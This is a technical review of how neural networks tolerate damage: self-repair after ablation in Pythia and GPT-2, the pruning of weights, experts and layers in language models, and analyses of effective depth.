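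Removing two related features together had about 74% of the sum of their separate effects, and removing three had about 59%. If each feature alone had an effect of 1, removing two would have an effect of about 1.5 and removing three about 1.8. The experiment covered eight groups of three features and 5,000 measured effects. The joint effect was smaller than the sum in 94% of these cases and larger in only seven cases. In most groups, removing the third feature after the other two added almost nothing.

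Kendiukhov interprets this as massive redundancy, with each feature carrying much the same information. The features clearly overlap in what they influence, but the results do not show that the model can do without them. The joint effect of removing two features is also smaller than the sum of their separate effects when the model needs both, because removing either one causes the full loss and removing the second adds nothing. If either feature could do the job alone, the joint effect would be larger than the sum, because removing only one would do little harm. Such cases are nearly absent in Geneformer, which is evidence against backups among the features tested. The measured effect may also level off when the disturbance is large, which would lower the ratios however the features interact.

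### The same damage in models of different sizes

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, compared self-repair across six Pythia models, which all trained on the same data in the same order. They used IOI and measured the gap between the logits of the correct name and the repeated name. The heads they damaged were retrieval heads, which attend to the correct name and raise its logit. They divided the result into five quantities:

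H = D − R − B − N.

- D, the *deficit*, is the direct contribution that the damaged heads lose.
- R, the *release*, is how much less the copy-suppression heads subtract after the damage.
- B, the *backup response*, is the net change in the direct contributions of all other heads and MLP blocks.
- N is the remaining change, which comes from the final normalisation.
- H, the *harm*, is how much the gap between the two names shrinks.

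The equation holds by definition, because N covers whatever the other terms leave out. Its use is to show where the repair comes from. In Pythia-410M, the damaged heads lost 0.797 logits of direct contribution, and the model made up for slightly more than that:

0.797 − 0.583 − 0.161 − 0.120 = −0.067.

The negative result means that the correct name ended up slightly further ahead than before the damage. In Pythia-12B, a similar deficit mostly reached the output:

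0.851 − 0.076 − 0.144 − 0.049 ≈ 0.58.

The researchers chose the heads and the strength of the damage on one set of 1,000 prompts, then measured the effects on 2,000 new ones.

| Model | Deficit D | Release R | Backup response B | Normalisation N | Harm H | Harm with backups held | Harm with backups and suppressors held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
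| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

*All values are in logits. "Held" means that the researchers kept the selected heads at the outputs they had produced in the undamaged model.*

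The three smaller models repaired all of the damage, and the three larger ones repaired between a third and a half of it. Most of the decline occurs between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. Release accounted for most of the repair at 410 million parameters but almost none at 1 and 1.4 billion, where other heads compensated instead. There is only one model of each size, so some of these differences may be due to chance in particular training runs.

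The larger models still had protective responses. When Gupta and colleagues prevented 34 responding heads in Pythia-12B from adjusting, the harm rose from 0.58 to 0.88, even though the net response of all surviving attention heads except the suppressors was only 0.07. When they also kept the suppressing heads from adjusting, the harm reached 1.02, more than the damaged heads had contributed directly. The damage therefore probably spreads to components that relied on the lost signal, and the protective responses prevent some of that wider harm. Because B is a net figure, helpful and harmful responses can cancel within it. The researchers suggest that such cancellation may explain the weaker net repair in larger models, but they have not tested this.

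To explain the decline in release, they propose that smaller models overshoot. In the four smallest models, the gap between the two names rose above its final value in the middle layers and then fell, while in the two largest it was widest at the output. The suppressing heads subtracted about 1.1 logits in the intact 410M model and 0.2 in the 12B model, so the smaller model had much more suppression to release. During training, suppression tended to develop alongside the overshoot, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it. However, the overshoot disappeared when the researchers compared the correct name with the average of all other tokens instead of with the other name.

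Milder damage gave a similar trend. When the researchers rounded the weights of retrieval heads to 4 bits, the share of the deficit that reached the output rose from 55% in Pythia-410M to 91% in Pythia-12B, with some variation in between. In OPT, another family of models, it rose from 41% at 125 million parameters to 98% at 6.7 billion. All these tests used IOI prompts built from templates, so larger models may still repair other abilities well.

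### Refining a provisional prediction

Rushing and Nanda offer a broader explanation, the *iterative inference hypothesis*, in which each layer reduces the remaining error in the model's provisional prediction. Several heads may be able to perform the same step, such as copying a name, and the first to do so also leaves a signal in the residual stream that the step is complete. If that head is removed, the signal is absent and a later head performs the step. The later head is following its usual rule, and would do the same in the intact model whenever an earlier head failed to act.

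Some evidence supports this account. The backup name movers also copy names in ordinary text, and they start copying them in IOI when researchers give them the input that the name movers normally receive. In GPT-2 Medium, one head's direct effect fell when Rushing and Nanda added three times the head's output to its input, which suggests that the head contributes less when its output is already present.

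*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) cites earlier work in which image classifiers with skip connections tolerated the loss of a layer, even when trained without random layer-skipping, while those without skip connections did not. The paper also found that removing any single layer except the first hardly affected a transformer's predictions. But skip connections carry earlier output past a missing layer, so this tolerance does not require later layers to correct anything.

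The hypothesis does not fit every component. Rushing and Nanda observed informally that models do not seem to compensate for the loss of heads that attend to the previous token or continue a repeated sequence. Many circuits also depend on several heads acting in a fixed order, so a later head has little opportunity to redo a missing step. When Gupta and colleagues hid the retrieval heads' output from the backup heads but left it available to the rest of the model, the backups hardly responded. The backups must therefore depend on changes that the damage causes in other components, not only on the absence of that output from their own input.

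### Which explanations imply selection for robustness

Self-repair through normalisation is not evidence for or against selection for robustness, because it follows from dividing by a smaller number. The share of self-repair it accounts for also depends on the measure. A 2% rescaling adds 0.3 to a logit of 15 but only 0.08 to a gap of 4 between the logits of two names. This may be one reason normalisation seems important in Rushing and Nanda's work and minor in IOI.

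Heads that suppress other components can lower the loss in an undamaged model by preventing bad copies and overconfidence. The recovery when damage releases this suppression is a side effect, so it does not imply selection for robustness either. Redundancy from iterative refinement is also a by-product, because correcting the errors of earlier layers is useful on every input, even in an undamaged model.

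The eight backup heads in GPT-2 small contribute to the task in the intact model and copy names in other text, which is enough to explain why training kept them. If they were useful only after a failure, they would be evidence that training selected for robustness. Robustness may have been an additional benefit, particularly if the model was trained with dropout, but the ablations cannot separate its effect from that of the heads' usefulness in the intact model.

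Training can change the amount of self-repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that when GPT-2 small was trained further on IOI, self-repair of one name-mover head increased steadily before shifting abruptly. Training may have favoured compensation, or all the heads involved in the task may have come to contribute more, which would also enlarge their responses.

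The "natural dropout" that McGrath and colleagues proposed remains the main explanation that involves selection for robustness without deliberate dropout. Nobody has yet tested it by varying how often training accidentally breaks components and then measuring self-repair. The Pythia comparison offers it little support, because larger models recovered less than small ones in IOI. Larger models have more spare capacity for backups, so a general pressure towards robustness should protect them at least as well, unless they suffer fewer accidents in training.

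## Pruning weights, neurons and experts

Unlike ablation, pruning removes a component permanently, and engineers often train the smaller model further. A pruned model can still work well for any of three reasons. The finished model may not have used the removed parts. The parts may have been necessary during training but not afterwards. Or the model may have used them until the remaining parts learned to replace them during retraining.

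| Claim | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The finished model did not use the parts | Remove them and test the model at once, on many kinds of input |
| Only training needed the parts | Train a new network without them from the start and compare it with the pruned one |
| The remaining parts learned to replace them | Compare accuracy just after pruning, accuracy after retraining, and the accuracy of a new network given the same amount of training |

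Accuracy after retraining cannot distinguish between these claims by itself.

### How pruning chooses what to remove

The simplest pruning method removes the weights closest to zero. But a small weight can matter if it multiplies a large input. Wanda therefore ranks weights by their size times the typical size of their input. It is one of six methods that Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compare in *Small LLMs*.

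Other methods estimate how much the loss would rise. At the end of training the slope of the loss is close to zero, so the rise depends mainly on curvature. If a weight w reads an input of typical size x, and the loss has curvature c with respect to the neuron's output, removing the weight raises the loss by about

½ · c · (wx)².

These criteria can each choose a different weight:

| | Weight A | Weight B | Weight C |
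|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the weight | **0.2** | 0.5 | 1 |
| Typical size of its input | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Size × input | 2 | **0.5** | 1 |
| Curvature c | 1 | 4 | 0.1 |
| Estimated rise in loss | 2 | 0.5 | **0.05** |

*Bold marks the weight that each criterion would remove.*

Pruning by size removes A, even though removing A would do the most damage. The three weights in this example feed different neurons, but weights that feed the same neuron share c, so ranking them by size times input gives the same order as ranking them by estimated loss. Wanda can leave c out because it only compares weights that feed the same neuron.

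Scoring weights one at a time fails when they duplicate each other. If a neuron receives two identical inputs, each with a weight of 0.5, both weights look useful, but either can be removed if the other is raised to 1. SparseGPT, another of the six methods, handles this by adjusting a layer's remaining weights to restore its output. When SparseGPT succeeds, the removed weights may therefore have contributed to the output until the remaining weights were adjusted to replace them.

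Whole neurons and layers can be scored in similar ways. FLAP multiplies the variance of a neuron's activity by the squared size of its outgoing weights, so a neuron with constant activity scores zero. Minitron-depth measures the loss after removing each run of consecutive layers, then prunes the run whose removal raises the loss least.

### From Optimal Brain Damage to lottery tickets

LeCun, Denker and Solla introduced the curvature-based estimate in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989). For the next three decades, most researchers treated pruning as a way to compress a trained network. In two 2019 papers, researchers used it to investigate why the network had to be large in the first place.

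Frankle and Carbin proposed the *lottery ticket hypothesis*, that a large random network contains a small subnetwork that could reach the same accuracy if trained alone. To find one, they trained the full network, removed its smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their starting values and trained again, usually repeating the cycle several times. These subnetworks learned well from their starting values but much less well from new random ones.

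On this account, extra width helps because it provides more candidates. A layer of 10 neurons contains 252 different groups of five, and a layer of 20 contains 15,504, so the wider layer is more likely to include a group with lucky initial weights. The other neurons would then have served only to make such a group more likely. But the procedure finds the lucky group only by training the full network first.

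Liu, Sun and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*. They pruned whole channels and layers from convolutional image classifiers, then trained networks of the same reduced shape from random weights. As Xu and colleagues recount, the new networks matched or beat the pruned ones, which suggested that pruning found a good architecture and that the inherited weights had little value. When they pruned individual weights instead, networks trained from scratch did worse than the pruned ones on larger tasks. The two papers are compatible because the lottery ticket procedure also removes individual weights.

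### Halving a language model or training a small one

Xu and colleagues repeated this comparison with language models. They trained a model with the architecture of Llama-3.1-8B on 200 billion tokens, used each of six methods to remove about half of its parameters, and retrained each pruned model on another 50 billion tokens. For each pruned model, they also trained models of the same shape from random weights, on either the same 50 billion tokens or all 250 billion. The table gives average accuracy on eight tests of common sense, science and reading. Random guessing would score about 34%, and the unpruned model scored 68.6%.

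| Method | What it removed | Just after pruning | After retraining | From scratch, 50 billion tokens | From scratch, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron-depth | 16 of 32 layers | 41.5% | 64.4% | 60.7% | 66.2% |
| Minitron-width | Residual-stream channels, MLP neurons | 33.5% | 66.3% | 59.9% | 67.5% |
| FLAP | Attention heads, MLP neurons | 48.6% | 66.5% | 57.7% | 65.1% |
| Sheared LLaMA | Residual-stream channels, MLP neurons | 63.3% | 65.9% | 58.4% | 65.3% |
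| Wanda | Individual weights | 64.3% | 68.1% | 61.6% | 67.2% |
| SparseGPT | Individual weights | 65.4% | 67.5% | 61.9% | 66.3% |

Of these results, Wanda's accuracy just after pruning is the best evidence that trained networks contain unused parts. Wanda removed half the weights without adjusting the rest, and accuracy fell by only 4.3 points. The model clearly depended on the layers that Minitron-depth removed, because accuracy fell by 27 points without them. Retraining on 50 billion tokens restored most of that loss, but a new model trained on the same tokens, without the inherited layers, scored only 3.7 points lower than the retrained one.

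A model can retain useful information even when pruning makes its score collapse. The pruned Minitron-width model scored no better than guessing, but after retraining it scored 6.4 points higher than a new model given the same training. The information in its remaining weights became usable only after retraining adjusted them.

When the new models trained on all 250 billion tokens, they overtook the pruned models that had lost whole layers but not those pruned by Wanda. The researchers conclude that inherited weights keep a lasting advantage only when pruning is fine-grained, but two of their results don't fit this. FLAP removes whole heads and neurons, yet its pruned model stayed 1.4 points ahead, a larger margin than Wanda's 0.9. The new model also finished 0.4 points ahead of the one pruned by a variant of SparseGPT that keeps exactly two of every four weights. The limited number of test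 questions alone gives each average an uncertainty of about 0.4 points, and the researchers did not measure how much results vary between training runs.

The new sparse models were also handicapped by having to train from random weights with half their connections permanently missing. The dense model with Minitron-width's shape, which has about the same number of parameters, reached 67.5% when trained from scratch, matching the retrained SparseGPT model and coming within 0.6 points of Wanda's. Much of the apparent value of inherited weights may therefore reflect the difficulty of training a sparse network from scratch.

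For the methods that remove whole parts, matching the number of tokens also favours pruning, because most of the pruned model's tokens were used to train a model nearly twice as large. By a rough count of parameters times tokens, the pruned model took about 60% more computation to train than the new one. Models pruned by removing layers still did worse than the new one.

A pruned model's advantage over a new model shrinks with longer retraining. With Minitron-depth, the advantage was 10.9 points after 10 billion tokens, 3.7 after 50 billion and 0.8 after 500 billion. Heavier pruning also shrinks the advantage, but only when the method removes layers.

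| Share removed | Advantage when removing layers | Advantage when narrowing the model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.7 points | 6.4 points |
| 62.5% | 1.2 | 8.0 |
| 75% | 0.7 | 5.0 |
| 81.3% | −0.2 | 5.1 |

*Accuracy of the pruned and retrained model minus that of a new model, both trained on the same 50 billion tokens.*

At 81.3%, Minitron-depth leaves only two of the 32 layers, while Minitron-width keeps all 32 and makes each one narrower.

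### What the extra weights do during training

If a sparse network works well but is hard to train from scratch, the removed weights may have been useful mainly during training. *AC/DC on a Budget* (Nittala, Gadhikar and colleagues, 2026) examines this using AC/DC, a training method that alternates between dense phases, which train every weight, and sparse phases, which train only the largest.

In an image classifier that ended with a tenth of its weights, most of those remaining had settled on their final sign by the end of the first dense phase. Later sign changes happened mainly in other dense phases. When removed weights returned, many were close to zero but had large gradients, so some grew and displaced weights that had survived the previous round of pruning. A weight that looks idle at one checkpoint may therefore become important later.

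The researchers then replaced the later dense phases with phases that updated only the current sparse network and a small share of the removed weights, those with the largest gradients. The new method matched AC/DC with much less computation. After the first dense phase, training still benefited from weights outside the current sparse network, but it needed only a few of them at a time.

### Small weights and harder tasks

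Pruning by size assumes that the smallest weights do little. Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023), in *Junk DNA Hypothesis*, argued that these weights matter on difficult tasks. They tested Vicuna-7B, an early open chat model, on exam questions, varying the difficulty by offering two, three or four possible answers and by changing the number of worked examples in the prompt. With five examples, they could remove the smallest 14% of weights without lowering accuracy, but with no examples, the same pruning lowered it. Pruning did more damage as tasks became harder, and later fine-tuning did not repair the damage on hard tasks. The damage from quantisation did not increase steadily with difficulty in the same way.

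Part of this pattern could come from measuring damage as a share of the unpruned model's score. Suppose a model can answer 40% of the questions and guesses the rest at random, and pruning reduces that 40% to 20%. With two options per question, accuracy falls from 70% to 60%, a relative drop of 14%. With four options, it falls from 55% to 40%, a relative drop of 27%, although the model has lost the ability to answer the same share of questions.

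Xu and colleagues used Wanda to remove half the weights of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, without retraining, and tested the pruned model on four-option science questions. Accuracy fell from 81.1% to 68.3% on the easy set and from 53.4% to 42.2% on the challenge set. Guessing would score 25% on average. Of the accuracy above that level, the model lost 23% on the easy set and 39% on the challenge set, which supports the claim that pruning hurts more on harder tasks.

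Retraining can repair this damage, however. The same pruning lowered the challenge-set score of the researchers' own 8-billion-parameter model from 46.3% to 42.4%, but retraining on 50 billion tokens raised it to 46.7%. That is far more training than ordinary fine-tuning provides, and the unpruned model might also have improved with it.

How much pruning can remove also depends on how the model learned, including the choice of optimiser, as the addition networks showed. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a model with 254 million parameters on formal logic before training it on 100 billion tokens of web text. With a third of its weights removed, it was as accurate as an unpruned model trained only on text. However, before pruning, the logic-trained model scored 87.4% on a set of language tasks and the text-only model scored 77.3%, so the logic-trained model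 could lose about ten points and still match the other.

### Removing experts from open-weight models

Many recent language models replace the MLP block in each layer with a *mixture of experts*, a set of smaller MLPs of which only a few process each token. A router scores the experts and selects, for example, the top eight of 256. The layer multiplies each selected expert's output f by a weight g from the router and sums the products g·f. Every expert has to stay in memory, even if the router rarely selects it. In one Qwen3.5 model, experts hold 116 billion of the 122 billion parameters (Tseng, Kaul and colleagues, 2026, *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models*).

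Training usually includes an extra loss term that encourages the router to use all experts equally, which directly discourages idle units. Tseng and colleagues report that usage is still very uneven.

When engineers delete an expert, the router sends that expert's tokens to the one with the next-highest score. The replacement therefore acts as a backup, but this rerouting follows from the routing rule and does not require selection for robustness.

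In *REAP the Experts*, Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025) removed half the experts from two large open-weight models without retraining. Their criterion, REAP, is the average size of an expert's weighted output, g·‖f‖, over the tokens the router sends to it.

| Test | Qwen3-Coder-480B, full | Half the experts | Kimi-K2, full | Half the experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 63.6% | 61.9% | 63.1% | 62.4% |
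| Fixing faults in real software | 54.0% | 52.2% | 55.4% | 57.6% |
| Using tools over several turns | 38.0% | 37.1% | 35.5% | 16.4% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 75.0% | 69.2% | 78.0% | 64.3% |

Coding scores barely fell, but general knowledge scores dropped in both models, and Kimi-K2 lost more than half its score on extended tool use. With a quarter of the experts removed, multiple-choice scores fell by less than a point, but Kimi-K2's score on extended tool use still dropped to 26.3%.

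These experts were expendable only for particular kinds of text. When Lasby and colleagues used general web pages instead of code to choose which experts to remove, coding ability collapsed in the models they tested, in some cases to zero. How often the router selects an expert is also a poor guide to whether it can be removed. Removing the least-used half of the experts reduced Qwen3-Coder-480B's coding score to 1%.

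A second comparison also suggests that the text used to choose which experts to remove affects how much accuracy the model loses. Lasby and colleagues used mathematical text to choose which half of the experts to remove from Qwen3-30B, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell only from 90.3% to 87.7%. *FN-Prune* (Li and Xu, 2027) applied REAP to the same model with Wikipedia text, and the score fell from 88.4% to 21.9%. Prompts and scoring may account for some of this difference. The criterion for choosing experts matters too, since the model scored 69.5% when Li and Xu used their own method with the same Wikipedia text. That method measures how much removing an expert's output would change the residual stream after the next normalisation step.

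Models with many experts generally tolerate more pruning. In *On the Utility and Factual Reliability of Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Yamaguchi, Palucha and colleagues (2026) chose which experts to keep for biomedical work. Qwen3.6, with 256 experts per layer, kept nearly all of its performance on biomedical writing and extraction tasks after losing half of them. Its performance fell by only 19% even when the half to remove was chosen at random, while that of GPT-OSS, with 32 experts per layer, fell by 75%. Outside biomedicine, however, both performance and factual reliability declined quickly. Model size and training also differ, so the number of experts is not the only factor. OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model with 64 experts per layer, fell to the level of guessing on a broad knowledge exam when Li and Xu removed half its experts with each of eleven compression methods.

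### Short answers and long ones

Heavy pruning seems to harm long answers more than short ones. *You Only Need 2/3 of the Chosen Experts* (2026) tests a related change, in which every expert stays in the model but the router selects fewer per token. With six experts per token instead of eight, Qwen3-30B kept 97.5% of its original score on knowledge questions and slightly more on mathematics and code. With two, it kept 60.4% on knowledge questions but only 13.5% on mathematics and code.

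Small errors accumulate over a long solution. If a solution takes 50 steps and each is correct 99% of the time, all 50 are correct in about 61% of attempts. At 95% per step, that falls to about 8%. Multiple-choice questions need only one answer each, so they may not reveal a decline that makes long calculations fail.

Removing experts can damage the form of a model's answers. *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026) reports that a 122-billion-parameter reasoning model, cut from 256 experts per layer to 64, repeated itself word for word until it reached its length limit. The model had already been quantised to about 2 bits per weight, which may have made it more fragile. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) tested Qwen3-30B on a web-hosting company's own tasks. Removing a quarter of the model's experts did little harm except when it had to generate text, where the typical failures were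 invalid data formats, broken layouts, answers that ran on too long and phrases left untranslated.

### Whether the removed experts were duplicates

Lasby and colleagues show that merging two experts into a fixed average causes an error that grows with the difference between their outputs and with how much the router varies the balance between them. Merging identical experts would therefore cause no error. Merging Qwen3-30B's experts down to half their number reduced its coding score from 55.8% to 39.7% at best, while deleting half with REAP left it at 54.1%. Most of the expendable experts were therefore probably not duplicates. Merging did slightly better than deletion on multiple-choice questions, and a better merging method might narrow the gap in coding.

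Some of the redundancy lies inside experts. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) removed half the content of experts without deleting whole experts. Four of the six models kept 83–88% of their performance, while the other two kept 61% and 66%.

Removing experts together can also cause more error than their separate scores suggest. Suppose two experts each contribute an output of size 1. If they serve different tokens, deleting both causes a squared error of 1 on each token, or 2 in total. If they serve the same token and their outputs point in the same direction, deleting both causes an error of 2, or a squared error of 4. Tseng and colleagues developed a criterion that penalizes removing experts that often work together. When they removed 40–50% of experts, it beat REAP in every test of extended coding work, by 2.8 points on average. The criterion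 uses the sizes of the outputs but not their directions, so it cannot identify duplicates.

Updating the weights of the remaining experts helps mainly after heavy pruning. In one test in *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026), this raised accuracy from 78% to 86% when 32 experts remained in each layer, but made no difference when 64 remained and accuracy was already 97%. Rerouting was enough with 64 experts, but pruning to 32 removed experts the model was using, and the others could take over part of their work only after their weights were updated.

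## Pruning whole layers

A layer is the largest part that engineers commonly prune, and early results suggested that many layers were expendable. *ShortGPT* (2024) reported that removing layers could cut a language model's parameters by about 25% while keeping up to about 90% of its performance. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) found that removing half of a model's layers had little effect on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but hurt mathematical ability, according to *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025). Models can lose layers with so little damage partly because of the way transformers add up their layers' outputs.

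### Equal updates to a growing sum

Each block of a transformer adds an update to the residual stream. Suppose every update has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the others, so no block repeats any part of another's update. After l blocks, the stream has length √l, and the latest update is 1/√l times as long as the stream.

| Block | Length of the stream | Relative size of the update | Similarity of the block's input and output |
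|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.97 |
| 64 | 8 | 0.125 | 0.99 |

The last column gives the cosine similarity between each layer's input and output, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Here it equals √(1 − 1/l). *ShortGPT* removes the layers with the highest similarity, so in this example it would remove the last layers first. But all 64 updates contribute equally to the final stream, so losing any one of them would change it by the same amount.

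Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, make a similar point using a score based on how quickly the similarity between layers falls as they get further apart. A low score is not a sign of wasted layers, because a model of L layers with perpendicular updates would score only 2L/(L + 1), which is 1.97 for 64 layers and always below 2. Fifteen of the sixteen language models they measured scored even lower, which they attribute largely to correlation between the updates rather than to unused depth.

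### The curse of depth

Many language models use pre-layer normalisation, which rescales the input to each block to a standard size but lets the residual stream itself grow as blocks add to it. If a stream of length 8 is rescaled to length 1, a change of length 1 in the stream shrinks to an eighth. Late blocks therefore respond weakly to what any single earlier block added.

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, find that nearly half the layers in models such as Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen are less effective than expected, and they attribute this to the arrangement just described. According to their analysis, the variance of the stream (roughly, its squared size) grows exponentially with depth. In the example above, it grows only in proportion to depth and reaches 64 at block 64. Growth of 10% per block would instead take it from 1 to about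 446 over 64 blocks. As the variance grows, the derivative of a deep block approaches the identity matrix, so a small change in the block's input comes out almost unaltered, as if the block were not there.

If the residual stream grows exponentially with depth, later updates must be larger than earlier ones, because equal-sized updates would produce at most linear growth. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) reports that the outputs of MLP blocks grow with depth, and faster than those of attention blocks. Later updates become small relative to the stream only if they grow more slowly than it does, which Csordás and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 70B.

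They suggest that weight decay is part of the reason late layers have less effect. At initialisation, normalisation gives every block's output the same expected size. Training could compensate for the growing residual stream by giving later blocks larger weights, but weight decay discourages this. On this account, late layers contribute less but still contribute something. Their experiments did not vary weight decay, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

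Sun and colleagues propose LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the normalised input of layer l by 1/√l to slow the growth of the variance. They report better pretraining results, which carried over to fine-tuning.

Later tests of LayerNorm Scaling were less favourable. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. LayerNorm Scaling lowered the loss slightly in the smaller model, from 2.18 to 2.16, but not in the larger one. At both sizes, the scaled model reached its best performance at an earlier layer than the standard model did, the opposite of the intended effect. In *LayerRoPE* (2026), models with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, while models with ordinary pre-layer normalisation kept improving up to 256 layers and got worse only at 512. Extra layers can thus keep lowering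 the loss well beyond the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, even with ordinary pre-layer normalisation, which supposedly wastes them.

### What the second half of the layers does

Csordás and colleagues tested whether later layers use the results of earlier ones. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on school mathematics problems, skipped one layer at a time and measured how much each later layer's update changed. If u is a layer's normal update and u′ its update after the skip, the effect is

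‖u − u′‖ / ‖u‖.

An effect of 0.1 means the update changed by a tenth of its length. For each pair of layers, the researchers took the largest effect over all tokens and prompts to catch dependences that mattered only occasionally.

Skipping a layer in the first half changed the updates made by later layers considerably, and much more than skipping one in the second half did. In a second test, the researchers skipped a layer only for the tokens up to some point in the text and measured the effect on the tokens after that point. Skipping second-half layers barely affected these later tokens, except for a few layers near the output. The second-half layers therefore seem to produce few intermediate results that the model reuses.

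Skipping a second-half layer still changed the next-token prediction about as much as skipping an earlier one, so these layers are not idle. When the researchers applied the model's final step to the stream at each layer, the resulting predictions began to approach the final one at about the depth where the layers stopped affecting each other. The second half mainly adjusts the next-token probabilities, and each layer does this largely independently of the others. This resembles the iterative refinement that Rushing and Nanda proposed to explain self-repair.

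The training objective may encourage this division of labour. A language model lowers its loss by matching the probabilities of all possible next tokens, even when the next token is unpredictable. Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers on mathematics questions and answers, and for some models computed the loss only on the answers. Those models used more of their layers to work out the answers. But the researchers examined only four examples in this part of the study.

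They also asked whether deeper models perform new kinds of computation. They took two independently trained Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters, and trained linear maps to predict the activity of each layer of the larger model from each layer of the smaller one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the middle of the 28-layer model corresponded to the middle of the 48-layer model. They conclude that the deeper model spreads the same computation over more, smaller steps. The match in layer order is good evidence that the two models go through similar stages, but weaker evidence that the larger one does nothing new, because any new computation would be in the part of its activity that the maps failed to predict.

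Layers that make smaller changes can still be useful. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) estimates that the part of a language model's loss that depends on depth falls roughly in proportion to 1/depth. The paper's explanation is that similar layers reduce error by averaging, much as the clones in wide image classifiers do. If so, many layers share a computation, and removing one of them can do little harm even though removing the whole group would do a lot.

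### Effective depth in larger models and on harder problems

In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) looked for where Qwen-2.5 models switch from building features to refining a prediction. Updates in the first half of these models mostly point against the residual stream and so erase part of it, while later updates point along the stream and strengthen what is already there. They defined effective depth as the layer where the average similarity between update and stream changes from negative to positive, and divided it by the total number of layers.

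| Model | Layers | Everyday situations | School mathematics | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| 1.5B, long reasoning | 28 | 64% | 61% | 64% |
| 7B | 28 | 61% | 43% | 61% |
| 7B, long reasoning | 28 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| 14B | 48 | 58% | 65% | 65% |
| 14B, long reasoning | 48 | 56% | 65% | 65% |
| 32B | 64 | 69% | 73% | 73% |
| 32B, long reasoning | 64 | 67% | 67% | 73% |

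*Effective depth as a share of all layers. The long-reasoning models are DeepSeek-R1-Distill versions of the models above them.*

The share of effective layers stayed at roughly 60–70% in most cases. Larger models had more effective layers, but also more layers beyond the switch. Training a model to write long chains of reasoning did not raise the share, so such models probably improve by using more tokens rather than by using more of their layers for each token. Five of the eight models used the same share of their layers for competition problems as for school problems. The share for competition problems was 3 and 6 percentage points higher in two of the long-reasoning models, and 18 points higher in the standard 7B model, whose figure for school mathematics was unusually low.

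These percentages depend on how the switch is defined. Hu and colleagues also tried defining it by when the provisional prediction approaches the final one, which usually put the switch between 75% and 95% of the way through the model. For one small model, this definition put it at 7% on school mathematics and 89% on competition mathematics, and the researchers acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. The comparison across sizes covers only three depths, because the two smallest models both have 28 layers.

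Csordás and colleagues likewise found that models did not use late layers more on harder mathematics problems or on questions that required more steps. Training on a specific task may change this somewhat. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on a relational reasoning task and found that the result depended on the training method. When the training preserved general language ability, the models did not reach plausible answers earlier on easier problems, but they did start combining information at earlier layers.

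### Removing a quarter of the layers

If the last 30–40% of layers only refined predictions that were already good enough, a model should still be able to reason after losing a quarter of its layers. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, tested this on several models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They removed 25% of each model's layers, then trained the pruned model on answers the intact model had written.

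The recovered Llama-3.1-8B kept about 90% of its original performance on classification tasks, where it only had to choose between listed answers, but 63% on generative tasks, where it had to write a solution, a program or a summary. The researchers then retrained all the weights of pruned models specifically on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, and tested them on new problems from the same set.

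| Model | Intact | Just after pruning | Best score after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.1% | – | 11.3% |

Small errors that accumulate over a long answer could explain part of this loss. To rule that out, the researchers gave Llama 200 arithmetic problems with one-token answers, such as (7 + 5) − 6, and checked whether it gave the correct digit the highest probability. Removing a single layer near the middle of the model substantially lowered accuracy, so the pruning had damaged arithmetic itself. The damage also appeared in longer solutions. One pruned model set up a problem about chickens correctly but calculated 32 × 6 as 364 instead of 192.

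Programming also depended on particular layers. Removing layer 23 from Qwen left many more mismatched parentheses in its programs. Summaries of news articles stayed about as good after most single-layer removals. A general loss of fluency does not explain these differences. Qwen and Llama still wrote largely fluent text after the removal of layers around those that mattered most for mathematics and code, while removing layer 24 from Mistral made it ramble after its answers without lowering its scores.

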